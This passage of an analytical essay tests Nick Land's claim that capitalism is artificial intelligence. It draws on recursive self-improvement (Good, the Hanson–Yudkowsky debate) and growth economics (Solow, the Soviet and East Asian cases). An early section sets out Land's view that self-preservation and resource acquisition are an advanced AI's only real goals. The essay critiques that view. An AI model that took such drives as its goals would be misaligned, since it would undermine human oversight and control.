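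But two processes can share a source of money and still be distinct. Textile profits paid for steam engines, but weaving and burning coal are different processes. In industrial capitalism, people came up with the ideas and used machines to carry them out. If AI research became fully automatic, machines would generate the ideas too, which looks like a new mechanism.

Land could reply that the circuit has only changed suppliers, just as mills were still mills after they went from water power to steam. That reply works only if the old supplier wasn't holding the circuit back. Raising and educating an engineer takes more than twenty years, while starting another copy of a program takes perhaps a few minutes. If good ideas were the scarce input, replacing people with programs would change the circuit's speed and possibly its law of growth. The size of that change would be the same whether one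 called it an acceleration of the old circuit or the start of a new one, so the choice between those descriptions would be largely verbal.

Land also admits that an intelligence explosion could happen separately from capitalism. *Teleoplexy* considers a route that runs through the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and grants that it would have "very distinctive features". A spy agency does not have to turn a profit. If it could bring about an intelligence explosion largely without markets, then machine intelligence is something that both capitalism and other institutions can produce.

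The Xenosystems posts give another reason for treating capital and AI as one, which is that both would end up with the same goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more capable, because these things help with nearly every goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that the final goal could still be almost anything, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Land disagrees, reversing means and ends as in the fisherman example. He thinks that Omohundro's drives are the only real goals, that every other supposed goal is a means that has outgrown its role, and that a system free to improve itself without limit will beat one that has to serve an outside purpose.

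AI safety readers have objected that Land mistakes a useful means for an end. A system whose goal is to cure malaria has good reason to become more intelligent, and equally good reason to keep that goal as it does. Suppose two systems can each grow 10% a year by reinvesting everything, but one spends a tenth of its gains on malaria and so grows 9%. After a century the other system is two and a half times as large. Over many centuries the advantage would be overwhelming, so Land has a point about selection. But the malaria system could also reinvest everything for a century, growing as fast as its rival, and start spending afterwards. Competition can therefore force a system to postpone its goals without making it lose them.

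### True by definition

In his 2017 text, Land defines capital as nothing more than "the abstract accelerative social factor". He concludes that anything able to feed acceleration consistently must be capital. On that basis he dismisses Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, whose 2013 manifesto called for technological acceleration without capitalism.

If a planning ministry with no private owners and no profits outgrew every market economy for fifty years, though, it would be capital by Land's definition. Srnicek and Williams would have everything they had asked for, yet Land's prediction that they must fail would still count as correct. That prediction was supposed to be about politics, but his definition guarantees only that he would call their success capital.

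Land's claim that capitalism and AI are identical raises a similar difficulty. In *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, The Dangerous Maybe notes that "all bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what the words mean, whereas "this bachelor is lonely" needs checking. Land's claim resembles the first statement, because he treats capitalism and AI as two names for one thing, yet it plainly needs checking. The Dangerous Maybe proposes that the claim is a fiction that is making itself true, and that a future singularity would show that AI had been part of the concept of capitalism from the start. A commenter replied that capitalism might contain tendencies towards AI without AI already being hidden inside it, and that whatever emerges will change what capitalism is.

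I think the commenter has the stronger argument, though an identity can be a discovery. Astronomers discovered that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus by tracking each one separately and finding that the tracks joined up. Land's definition rules out such a discovery because it gives no way to identify capital except by the acceleration it is supposed to explain.

### Fate and agency

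*Unknown Lands* (2025), Lê's book-length guide to Land, is the most sustained sympathetic reading of recent years, although Hurst (2026), in *Land Down Under*, reports that Lê wrote most of it in 2017–18. Lê's own view has since become even more sweeping than Land's. In their conversation he defines capitalism as a system in which producers treat better means of production as an end in itself and competition decides which improvements are real. He argues that every goal-directed intelligence does this to some degree. On this view, politics can speed capitalism up or slow it down but can never escape it.

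Land says he agrees with a huge amount of this, but raises the historical objection himself. Libertarians also had a theory on which capitalism was the only arrangement that made sense, and they ended up on the political margins while states did other things. Their example shows that the only sensible option can still fail to happen. A few minutes later he half withdraws the objection and compares the problem to Calvinist predestination, where God has settled the outcome and people must act anyway. The comparison seems accurate to me, and unflattering to a theory that also claims to explain economic history.

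Critics mostly attack this move from tendency to inevitability. Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, credits Land with recognizing that technical systems change faster than societies can deliberate about them. But he thinks Land inflates a historical tendency into an agent and so neglects class conflict, colonial violence and law. Tuomas grants that automation keeps the idea of capital escaping human control from being pure fantasy, but he points to the climate crisis, in which the growth that is meant to end in a singularity also damages the conditions for growth. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) treats Land as accelerationism's sharpest thinker and looks for a moral outlook that can face his argument without giving up human agency.

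### A version that could be false

A testable version of Land's argument needs different definitions, with "capital" meaning what economists mean by it and "capitalism" meaning private investment for profit. Under these definitions, the argument still contains the substantial claim that profit-seeking investment has made economies better at improving their own methods, and that each round of improvement depends less on human labour and judgment than the last.

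This version doesn't require capital to be an agent or a singularity to be inevitable, but it could still be wrong for several reasons. Researchers might need more and more effort to achieve the same proportional gain, so the economy would improve its tools without improving its ability to improve them. Machines might take over factory work without reducing the number of people needed to invent the next machine. The link with profit might also be weak. If public laboratories with no prospect of a return could automate research as quickly as companies can, capitalism would be one of several ways to reach machine intelligence, and Land's claim that the two are a single process would be wrong even in this modest form.

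## Whether an industrial economy counts as recursive self-improvement

The testable form of Land's argument depends on whether an economy gets better at improving itself or only gets richer and better equipped. The first would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. I. J. Good argued that machines could do this, and his argument sets a standard for judging whether an economy does.

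### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needs only a few lines to reach an intelligence explosion.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
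4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

The weak point is the step from line 3 to line 4. Suppose engineers with a design skill of 1 spend fifty years building a machine with a skill of 2. The machine is a better designer than they are, but a machine with a skill of 3 may be too hard for it to design. Ord notes that Good assumes, without saying so, that the process can repeat. For it to keep repeating without dying out, designers must get better at least as fast as the next design gets harder.

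Line 2 separates Good's machine from the machines of the industrial age. A steam engine far surpasses any person at pumping water, but pumping water doesn't help anyone design a steam engine. Good's machine excels at designing machines, the activity that produced it. That is why he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

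### Three tests

When a baker spends her earnings from bread on more flour, her output returns as an input. If she gave the bread away instead, her next batch would be smaller. Under this "return test", an output feeds back into a process if removing it would shrink the next round.

She might also buy a better oven. The tool test is to give the bakery the same flour and hours of work as before and see whether it makes more bread.

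A bakery that gets a better oven may be no better at inventing ovens. The inventor test is to identify whatever produces the improvements and check whether the loop has made it better at producing the next one. The number of inventors has to stay the same, because a firm that hires ten times as many engineers may find more improvements without any engineer getting better at the job.

A process can pass the inventor test and still level off. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects a 2008 exchange of blog posts between Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler can also optimize itself, but this normally helps only once, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slow one. Yudkowsky considers a compiler that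 runs out of time before it has tried everything, so that a faster version would find more to improve. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth the size of the one before, the total rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%.

Yudkowsky compares this with the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction dies away. In Fermi's first self-sustaining reaction the average was 1.0006, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. The team had reached that point by pulling a control rod out another twelve inches. The growth was still only exponential, and a self-improving process that accelerates has to grow faster than that.

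EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer to Good's idea than any compiler. It solved problems using rules of thumb, some of which revised other rules, including the ones that did the revising. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a person beforehand. Yudkowsky considers it more recursive than humans or natural selection, but it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, even with Lenat helping to weed out the bad ones.

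Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include gains that fizzle out and cases where people still do almost all the work. This usage is reasonable, but it means we can't tell from the label alone whether an explosion will follow.

### Six hard cases

| Process | Does output return? | Better tools? | Better inventor? | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at compound interest | Yes | No | No | The interest rate |
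| A colony of bacteria | Yes | Slowly, by mutation | Almost never | Mutation and selection |
| Machine tools | Yes | Yes | No | The machinist |
| Chips used to design chips | Yes | Yes | In part | The engineers' brains |
| Organized science | Yes | Yes | In part | The scientists' brains |
| An AI laboratory | Yes | Yes | In part, and directly | The researchers' brains |

Money lent at 5% interest earns 5p per pound in the fiftieth year, just as it did in the first. The borrowers decide how to use it, and any improvement happens in their businesses. Yudkowsky mentions Warren Buffett, whose returns beat the economy's for decades, but even his company grew mostly by compound interest.

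**Bacteria.** A cell that divides every twenty minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, each roughly as good as its ancestor. Occasionally a copying error produces a cell that digests its food better, and its descendants take over. Over many generations the colony therefore passes the tool test. But better digestion doesn't change mutation and selection, the processes that produce these improvements. A bigger colony tries more mutations, but it searches in the same way. Yudkowsky gives the evolution of sex as a rare exception, because it changed natural selection itself by shuffling genes into new combinations. Evolution can't favour such a change for benefits that are a thousand generations away, so the change must also help its carriers soon.

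A lathe can cut the long screw that guides the cutting tool of the next lathe, but it copies the errors in its own screw into the new one. Accuracy improves when a machinist measures the error and works out how to cancel it. The better lathes that result make better parts for steam engines, looms and other lathes. This loop depends on the machinist's insight, which no lathe can produce.

Draughtsmen once laid out chips by hand. Now software running on existing chips works out where to put the billions of transistors on new ones, and faster chips let it search through more arrangements. Engineers still decide what a chip should do and how to organize it. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if those engineers thought a million times faster. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for decades while the engineers' neurons ran at the same speed. He argues that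 faster engineers would have to mean faster progress, though he declines to say by how much. They would still have to wait for somebody to build the factories. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops because closing the production loop also takes robots.

**Science.** A telescope or a published theorem helps with the next discovery, and science has also changed how people search. With statistics, controlled experiments and a library, a person can find things that an equally clever ancestor could not, so organized science passes the inventor test in part. But a scientific method is still instructions for a brain that nobody has redesigned. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chimpanzees, who would not get far if told to test their ideas by experiment. He also points out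 that nobody can repeat the steps that led Newton to calculus and get a calculus twice as powerful. Every discovery has to be a new one, so the returns are far less regular than interest on a savings account.

**An AI laboratory.** A laboratory that builds AI also uses AI to do some of its inventing. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments on them. How much this matters depends on which part of the research the models take over. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to find a better training method, and a model cuts that fifth to nothing. Research then goes 25% faster. Coding now takes no time, so the next model can speed up research only by taking over some of the other work, such as choosing what to try or judging what a result means.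 In March 2025 Davidson and colleagues believed that people still did almost all the thinking that went into improving AI, which left this loop weak. By the laboratories' own figures, the models' share has grown a great deal since then.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI program could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson estimated the chance that one program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%. To explain why they disagreed, they had to say what kind of process an economy already is.

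Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that asks investors for money to improve a set of tools it has chosen because they are useful for improving one another. It plans to work in secret until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He argued that tools that help improve other tools are everywhere, and that a group of them occasionally improves very quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. At most three in all of history were big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy, and those rare changes are the pattern behind his growth modes.

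The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people think, including the people building better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thinks Engelbart's insights were right, but that a tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

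A firm that does get ahead also struggles to stay ahead, because rivals copy it, hire its staff or buy its products. Early humans kept their lead over chimpanzees because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. Farmers and industrialists had smaller leads because other people could see and copy what they did. Hanson expected AI to be more like industry in this respect.

Yudkowsky replied that in all of these examples the process making the improvements stayed mostly unchanged, whereas a self-improving AI could rewrite its own design. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but with rare exceptions they did not change natural selection. The human brain produced science and industry, but they have not redesigned the brain, which has much the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Progress still sped up because one invention opens the way to others, but the brains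 doing the inventing worked at a roughly constant rate.

To show what difference this makes, he described a labourer who pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, so that a graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the same graph would be exponential. Past growth, on this view, is like the straight line, and extending it can't tell anyone what happens once the output feeds back into the speed. (Exponential growth is still not an explosion.)

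This also gave him a different explanation of Engelbart's failure. Suppose a word processor makes a writer 20% more productive by saving time on typing and correcting. If typing is really a tenth as important as Engelbart thought, because most of writing is thinking of something good to say, the true gain is 2%. The gain in designing the next computer is smaller still. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by 0.5%.

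### Each side's best reply

Yudkowsky had written that changes to whatever does the inventing, such as sex or science, are followed by eras in which everything moves faster. Hanson's best reply was to check this against history. He thought perhaps two of five dramatic events in the fossil record fitted. Writing arrived at roughly the same time as farming, but farming seems to have led to writing, since few people could write and their writing did little to help with crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. If earlier speed-ups had other causes, he asked, why expect a change of this kind to cause the next one?

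Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy would replace the old kind, and the land would then support fewer wolves. Evolution would have found a better design while the population fell, so the number of wolves, or of people, is a poor guide to how fast a search finds better designs. The point is fair about wolves, but it leaves Yudkowsky with a theory that is hard to check against any record, and Hanson told him he hoped it connected to some other data.

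Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as "recursive", since every new thing that people learn to change makes it easier to improve everything else. Yudkowsky had the better argument here. A compiler that speeds itself up once has improved, and so has an office worker with a computer, but neither improvement necessarily increases the capacity to make the next one. The inventor test identifies the improvements that do increase it.

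Yudkowsky and Hanson are more evenly matched on copying. Yudkowsky said that people couldn't install an AI's better way of thinking in their own heads, so they would be in the position of the chimpanzees. Hanson asked why the improvement wouldn't soon spread to other AIs. Both could easily be right. If several laboratories had self-improving systems and kept copying one another, no single system would pull far ahead of the others, but the group might still leave human inventors behind. Hanson's argument about copying is therefore mostly about who would lead, and much less about how fast the group would improve.

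### What survives of Land's claim

Capitalism already improves itself in a strong sense, because some of the tools that reinvested profit pays for, from printed books to chip-design software, make inventors more effective. Hanson is right that this happens across the whole economy, through trade and imitation, and that it doesn't need a single mind in charge.

The feedback loop in an industrial economy is incomplete because it does not directly improve the inventor's brain. An economy can feed more inventors, school them, equip them and put them in touch with one another, but it has never been able to make their brains run faster, redesign them, or copy a trained one. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls Good's idea "cognitive reinvestment". Marx's mill owner reinvests money, while Good's machine reinvests its skill at design. Land treats the machine's reinvestment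 as an extension of the mill owner's, but the mill, like Marx's automatic factory, still needs people to invent its next machine.

Yudkowsky imagined an in-between case, a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. He found it plausible that the economy would then double about every seven years, because the drugs would improve the inventor a little while leaving most of it unchanged. A society that could make such drugs would pass the inventor test in Good's sense without first building an ultraintelligent machine.

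The fixed design of the human brain explains less than Yudkowsky wanted it to. Growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry while the brain stayed much the same, so the brain can't have capped the growth rate in either case. Going beyond that design might therefore matter less than it seems, or it might matter enormously. Past growth can't settle which, because people did the inventing in every period on record. EURISKO, a program that could revise its own heuristics but eventually stopped making progress, is a small reason not to assume the second.

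Land's defenders could object that the inventor test should apply to the whole research system, with its universities, journals, laboratories and firms, rather than to individual scientists. That system has improved far more than any brain has, so on this reading capitalism has been passing the test for at least two centuries. The objection is a good one, but it turns the claim into a question of measurement, because a research system that improves every year speeds up progress only if it improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

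## Diminishing returns: why reinvestment alone does not run away

A mill owner can spend his profit on better looms or on more looms of the same kind. Buying more of the same kind requires no invention, so it shows what accumulation can do when methods don't change.

If ten weavers mind one loom each and the owner installs ten more looms, each weaver has to mind two. The mill makes more cloth, but not twice as much, because a loom with a broken thread has to wait while the weaver is busy at the other one. A third loom for each weaver adds even less. Economists call this diminishing returns. When other inputs stay fixed, each added unit of one input raises output by less than the one before. This is the main reason most economists doubt that reinvestment alone can sustain growth, let alone speed it up.

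### When saving sets the growth rate

The economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, working separately in the 1930s and 1940s, built models in which output is proportional to capital. Suppose £3 of capital produces £1 of output a year, and people save 12% of output after covering the wear on their machines. Then £100 of output brings £12 of new capital, which adds £4 of output, so the economy grows 4% a year. If people save 24%, it grows 8% a year and keeps growing at that rate.

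In this kind of model every machine needs a crew of a certain size, so if capital grows 4% a year and the workforce 1%, there are soon too few workers and machines stand idle. If the workforce grows faster than capital, unemployment rises without end. An economy avoids both problems only if the two rates happen to match. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), called this a knife-edge and argued that it came entirely from the assumption that machines cannot replace workers in production. When he dropped that assumption, the knife-edge disappeared. The Australian economist Trevor Swan published the essentials of the same model that year, as Solow noted half a century later in a speech quoted in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009).

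International lenders kept using the older formula. If a poor country wants to grow 5% a year and needs £3 of capital per £1 of output, it must invest 15% of its output. If it saves only 9%, the formula gives a gap of 6% of output for foreign aid to fill. This reasoning implies that aid raises investment one for one, and that growth has a fixed relation to investment over short periods. The development economist Easterly tested both implications and found strong evidence against them.

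### Where accumulation stops

A common version of Solow's model uses this formula:

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital and L is the number of workers. The exponents match the shares of income that go to owners of capital (roughly a third) and to workers (the rest). Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by the cube root of 2, a gain of 26%. To double output with the same workers, the economy needs eight times as much capital.

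If nothing wore out and the workforce never grew, capital would follow the growth equation with r = ⅓, and each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the one before. But machines wear out, and new workers need equipment. Suppose people save a quarter of output, and each year the economy needs new capital worth 6% of the existing stock, 5% to replace what has worn out and 1% to equip new workers.

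| Capital ÷ yearly output | New capital, % of stock | Needed for wear and new workers | Growth of capital per worker | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 19% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 6% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 6% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 4.2 | 6% | 6% | 0 | 0 |

Capital stops growing faster than the workforce when 0.25 × Y = 0.06 × K, which means capital is about 4.2 times output. Total output still grows 1% a year because the workforce does, but output per worker stays constant. Economists call this the steady state. An economy that loses half its factories in a war gradually returns to it. So does one that has too much capital, because its investment is too small to offset wear and workforce growth.

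If people double their saving rate, to half of everything they produce, the ratio of capital to output also doubles, to about 8.3. Cubing the formula gives Y³ = K·L², and dividing both sides by Y·L² gives (Y/L)² = K/Y. Output per worker is therefore the square root of the ratio of capital to output, so doubling the ratio multiplies output per worker by the square root of 2, a 41% increase.

This takes decades. Output per worker grows 2% in the first year, which would look like a permanent improvement. After 17 years it is 22% higher and growing 0.7% a year, and after 35 years it is 32% higher. The gain also comes only once, because doubling the saving rate again would leave nothing to consume. People end up consuming 6% less than before, because they produce 41% more but keep only half of it to live on instead of three-quarters. The yearly return on a unit of capital, before subtracting wear,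 falls from 8% to 4%. Marx predicted a similar decline, but this one comes from giving the same workers more machines.

Solow also diagrams an economy that runs away for a while. With a different production formula, an economy can have three steady states, and the middle one is unstable. An economy with slightly more capital per worker than the middle state earns enough to accumulate more, which lets it accumulate more still, until capital per worker levels off at the upper state. Poor countries just below the middle state would have good reason to want one large push of investment to get past it.

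### What growth accounting credits to capital

Output per worker in rich countries kept rising, so something besides accumulation must have raised it. In 1957 Solow proposed a way to measure this other contribution, which economists now call growth accounting. The method multiplies the growth of capital by capital's share of income and the growth of labour by labour's share, then subtracts both from the growth of output. If output grows 3% a year, capital 3% and labour 1%, and capital's share is one third, then capital accounts for 1 point of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3. This remainder is called total factor productivity, and it includes better methods along with every error in the other figures.

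Solow applied this to the American economy outside farming from 1909 to 1949. Output per hour of work roughly doubled, from 62 cents to $1.28. He credited about 8 of the 65 additional cents to greater capital per worker, which left seven-eighths of the increase unexplained by capital. John Kendrick, who assembled much longer series in 1961, attributed 80% of the growth in output per worker between 1869 and 1953 to productivity.

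Defenders of the capital-feedback account can fairly object that many new methods arrive inside new machines, so a country that stopped investing would also stop improving, and that it is artificial to credit a loom's design to productivity and its iron to capital. But growth accounting can also give capital too much credit. If productivity rises 1% a year in Solow's model, output per worker rises 1.5%, because higher output pays for more capital. The accounting credits the extra half point to capital, although it would not have occurred without the better methods. Investment and invention need each other, but the accounting still shows that the United States would have been far poorer in 1949 if it had only added more of the machines it had in 1909.

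### How easily machines replace workers

How fast returns diminish depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of using machines and firms respond by using 1% more machinery per worker, the elasticity is 1, as in the cube-root formula. Below 1, the scarce input limits output, and above 1, the inputs replace each other readily.

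The differences are small at first but become very large. Each row of the table shows how many times larger output becomes in an economy where capital initially earns a third of income and the workforce stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Capital × 2 | Capital × 10 | Capital × 100 | Capital × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 31 |
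| 2 | 1.30 | 3.0 | 16 | 126 |
| Output proportional to capital | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.4, no number of machines can raise output by more than 31%. The first column also shows why economists find the elasticity hard to measure. Doubling capital per worker raises output by only one percentage point more with an elasticity of 1.25 than with 1, and the doubling takes a country years or decades, during which much else changes.

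### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested reinvestment on a large scale. In *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, Allen (2001) reports that planners raised investment from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% by the mid-1930s and used a growing share of the country's steel and machinery to make more steel and machinery. He also simulated the economy under different policies. If that share had stayed at 7% and firms had hired only workers whose output covered their wages, capital outside farming would have risen from 136 billion roubles in 1928 to 163 billion in 1939. Raising the share to 23% brings the 1939 figure to 259 billion. Letting firms overspend to meet their output targets, which put idle people to work, brings it to 318 billion. Forcing peasants into collective farms, which killed many of them, adds only 8% more, bringing the simulated total to the actual figure of about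 345 billion.

Early Soviet growth looks like the Harrod–Domar model because labour was plentiful. In 1928 the Soviet Union had a huge rural population with too little useful work, so there were workers to run new machines. By the 1970s, in Allen's account, everyone had a job. Output growth fell from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2.0% a year in 1980–85, although capital was still growing 6.3% a year. Growth accounting implies that capital, labour and land together should have produced growth of 2.5% a year in 1980–85, so productivity fell by half a point a year.

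Economists have long disputed whether productivity fell. In 1970 the American economist Martin Weitzman argued that Soviet technology had improved steadily, and that growth slowed because machines were a poor substitute for workers. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, agreed, using data up to 1987. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, reproduces their figures, in percent per year.

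| | 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Capital per worker | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Productivity, if the elasticity is 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Productivity, if the elasticity is 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The same history implies a collapse of innovation in one row and steady innovation in the next. Easterly and Fischer chose the lower elasticity because it fitted the data almost perfectly. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), Beare found a simple error in their formula. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that the formula made the level of technology jump whenever its growth rate changed from one decade to the next. If progress had slowed in 1960 from 2.9% a year to 1.35%, for example, the formula would have cut the level of Soviet technology by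 about 14% at once. The data contain no such drop, so the estimated rate of progress was bound to come out nearly constant.

Saul reports that correcting the error raises the elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75 and makes the margins of error much wider. Technical progress then falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concluded that one can learn almost nothing about the elasticity from the data. Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism in their *Reply to Brendan Beare* but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul notes that technical progress also falls strongly in that model, so both explanations may be right. Bairam (1990), in *Capital-Labour Substitution and Slowdown in Soviet Economic Growth*, had used a different method and found an elasticity below 1 that was falling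 quickly.

Evidence from factories is easier to interpret. Popov describes a late-Soviet machine-building industry with 63 workers for every 100 machines. Across industry, about a quarter of the jobs in main production were vacant, and a Soviet machine ran for about half as many hours a year as an American one. He blames the planners, who had to meet each year's output targets. Replacing an old machine meant stopping production, so they built new plants beside the old ones. Only about 30% of Soviet industrial investment replaced worn-out equipment, compared with 50–60% in American manufacturing. Allen rejects diminishing returns as the explanation and blames disastrous investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military.

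These accounts differ on how avoidable the slowdown was. A better-run Soviet Union would probably have slowed later and less. But even in Allen's account, the easy growth ended when the spare workers ran out, and none of the accounts describes investment speeding up growth after that.

### East Asia

South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore also invested heavily, and they became rich. In 1995 the economist Alwyn Young measured how much of their growth came from inputs, including capital, a rising share of people in work and better schooling. He found that from the mid-1960s to about 1990, productivity grew 2.3% a year in Hong Kong, 2.1% in Taiwan, 1.7% in South Korea and only 0.2% in Singapore. Apart from Singapore's, these rates are respectable, but they are much less remarkable than the growth of output.

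In 1994 Paul Krugman used Young's early results to compare East Asia with the Soviet Union and to predict a similar slowdown. Singapore had raised the employed share of its population from 27% to 51% and investment from 11% of output to over 40%, and it could not repeat either increase.

Easterly and Fischer's own comparison weakens Krugman's parallel. Capital grew relative to output at least as fast in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as in the Soviet Union, yet productivity in the three Asian economies rose by roughly 2% a year. Popov points out that fast growth lasted three or four decades in East Asia and only one in the Soviet Union. In 2002 Chang-Tai Hsieh used prices to challenge Young's figure for Singapore. If Singapore had accumulated capital without improving its methods, the return on capital should have fallen steeply, but he found that it had not. The Asian economies borrowed better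 methods while they accumulated capital, and perhaps Singapore did so more than Young's figures show. Their experience supports Solow's view that heavy investment can bring a long burst of growth, and that its length depends on whether methods improve too.

### Capital that never runs into diminishing returns

Some economists avoid diminishing returns by counting schooling, know-how and the organization of firms as capital, since people accumulate these too. If they can replace raw labour without limit, output may be proportional to capital. This is called the AK model, after its formula Y = A·K, where Y is output, K is capital and A is a constant. Robots able to do every job would have much the same effect. If each £1 of capital produces a third of a pound of output a year, 5% of capital wears out each year and people save a quarter of output, the economy grows 3.3% a year. Doubling the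 saving rate permanently raises growth to 11.7% a year. In Solow's model, it eventually raises output by 41% but doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

A permanent effect of that size should be easy to see. Between 1950 and 1985, the Soviet Union roughly doubled the share of output it invested, from 15% to over 30%, yet its growth fell throughout. Defenders of AK models can answer that central planning wasted the investment, or that the planners should have invested in know-how instead of factories. The first answer is plausible, but a theory is hard to test if its defenders explain every such failure by special circumstances.

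The other way out is an elasticity above 1. Solow worked through a case with an elasticity of 2 in which capital and output per worker rise without limit if people save enough and capital is productive enough. Those conditions are hard to meet. In the table's economy with an elasticity of 2, the yield on each unit of capital falls towards a ninth of its starting level as capital piles up. If capital began at three times yearly output, £1 of it would eventually yield less than 4p a year. Even if people saved everything they produced, that wouldn't cover the 6p needed each year to replace worn-out capital and equip new workers. With an elasticity of 1.25, the yield falls to well under a penny.

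The figure of 1.25 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who in 2014 studied why workers' share of income had fallen in most countries since about 1980. Investment goods such as computers had become cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, firms respond by buying so many more of these goods that capital's share of income rises, so workers' share should fall most where their prices fell most. Karabarbounis and Neiman found this pattern across countries and attributed about half of the worldwide fall in workers' share to cheaper investment goods.

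Most other evidence points to a value below 1. In 2022 Sebastian Gechert and his colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but they found that researchers tended to publish larger estimates more often than smaller ones. Studies that compared countries, as Karabarbounis and Neiman did, also gave higher figures. After correcting for these and other problems, Gechert's team arrived at about 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) used data on individual American factories to estimate a value between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

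The elasticity is probably below 1 in existing economies. But the estimates reflect the machines firms could buy at the time, and an invention that let machines do new jobs could raise both the elasticity and capital's share of income. The dispute matters less than it seems because, even at an elasticity of 1.25, growth from capital deepening would fade in an economy where capital earns a third of income. Only a much larger change would let accumulation sustain growth by itself.

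### Steady growth at best

If that change came and output were proportional to capital (r = 1 in the growth equation), growth would be exponential. The AK economy above would grow 28% a year if people reinvested all their output, instead of spending some of it elsewhere as Land accuses them of doing. The growth rate would rise only while the saving rate was rising, and the saving rate can't exceed 100%.

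Solow's case with an elasticity of 2 is not explosive either. Capital grows fastest when it is scarce, and its growth rate then falls towards a positive constant, so the economy never stops growing.

For r to be above 1, output would have to more than double when capital doubles. It is hard to see how more of the same machines could do this, since a second loom would have to add more cloth than the first. Even a second mill with its own weavers only doubles the cloth, and Solow's model leaves out the scarcity of good land, which would make the second mill's site a little worse. Two mills make each other more productive only by sharing something that both can use at once, such as the design of a better loom.

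## Hyperbolic growth: when more output brings more ideas

Two thousand mills can use the same loom design at once, although each loom serves only one weaver at a time. Economists call goods like the design non-rival, and in 1990 the American economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on them. Roodman quotes Romer's example of iron oxide. A century earlier, people who wanted something to look at could use it only as a pigment. By 1990 they could put it on plastic tape to make video recordings, because they had found better instructions for using the same material.

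A second copy of every factory, worker and field would double output if the designs stayed the same, and more than double it if people had improved the designs in the meantime. In Roodman's example, an economy's output is its technology multiplied by its other inputs, which are workers, machines and skills. Technology and the other inputs all start at 1, and in each generation every input that can grow gains as many units as the economy was producing. The table extends his arithmetic by one generation.

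| Generation | Output if technology never changes | Output if technology grows too |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
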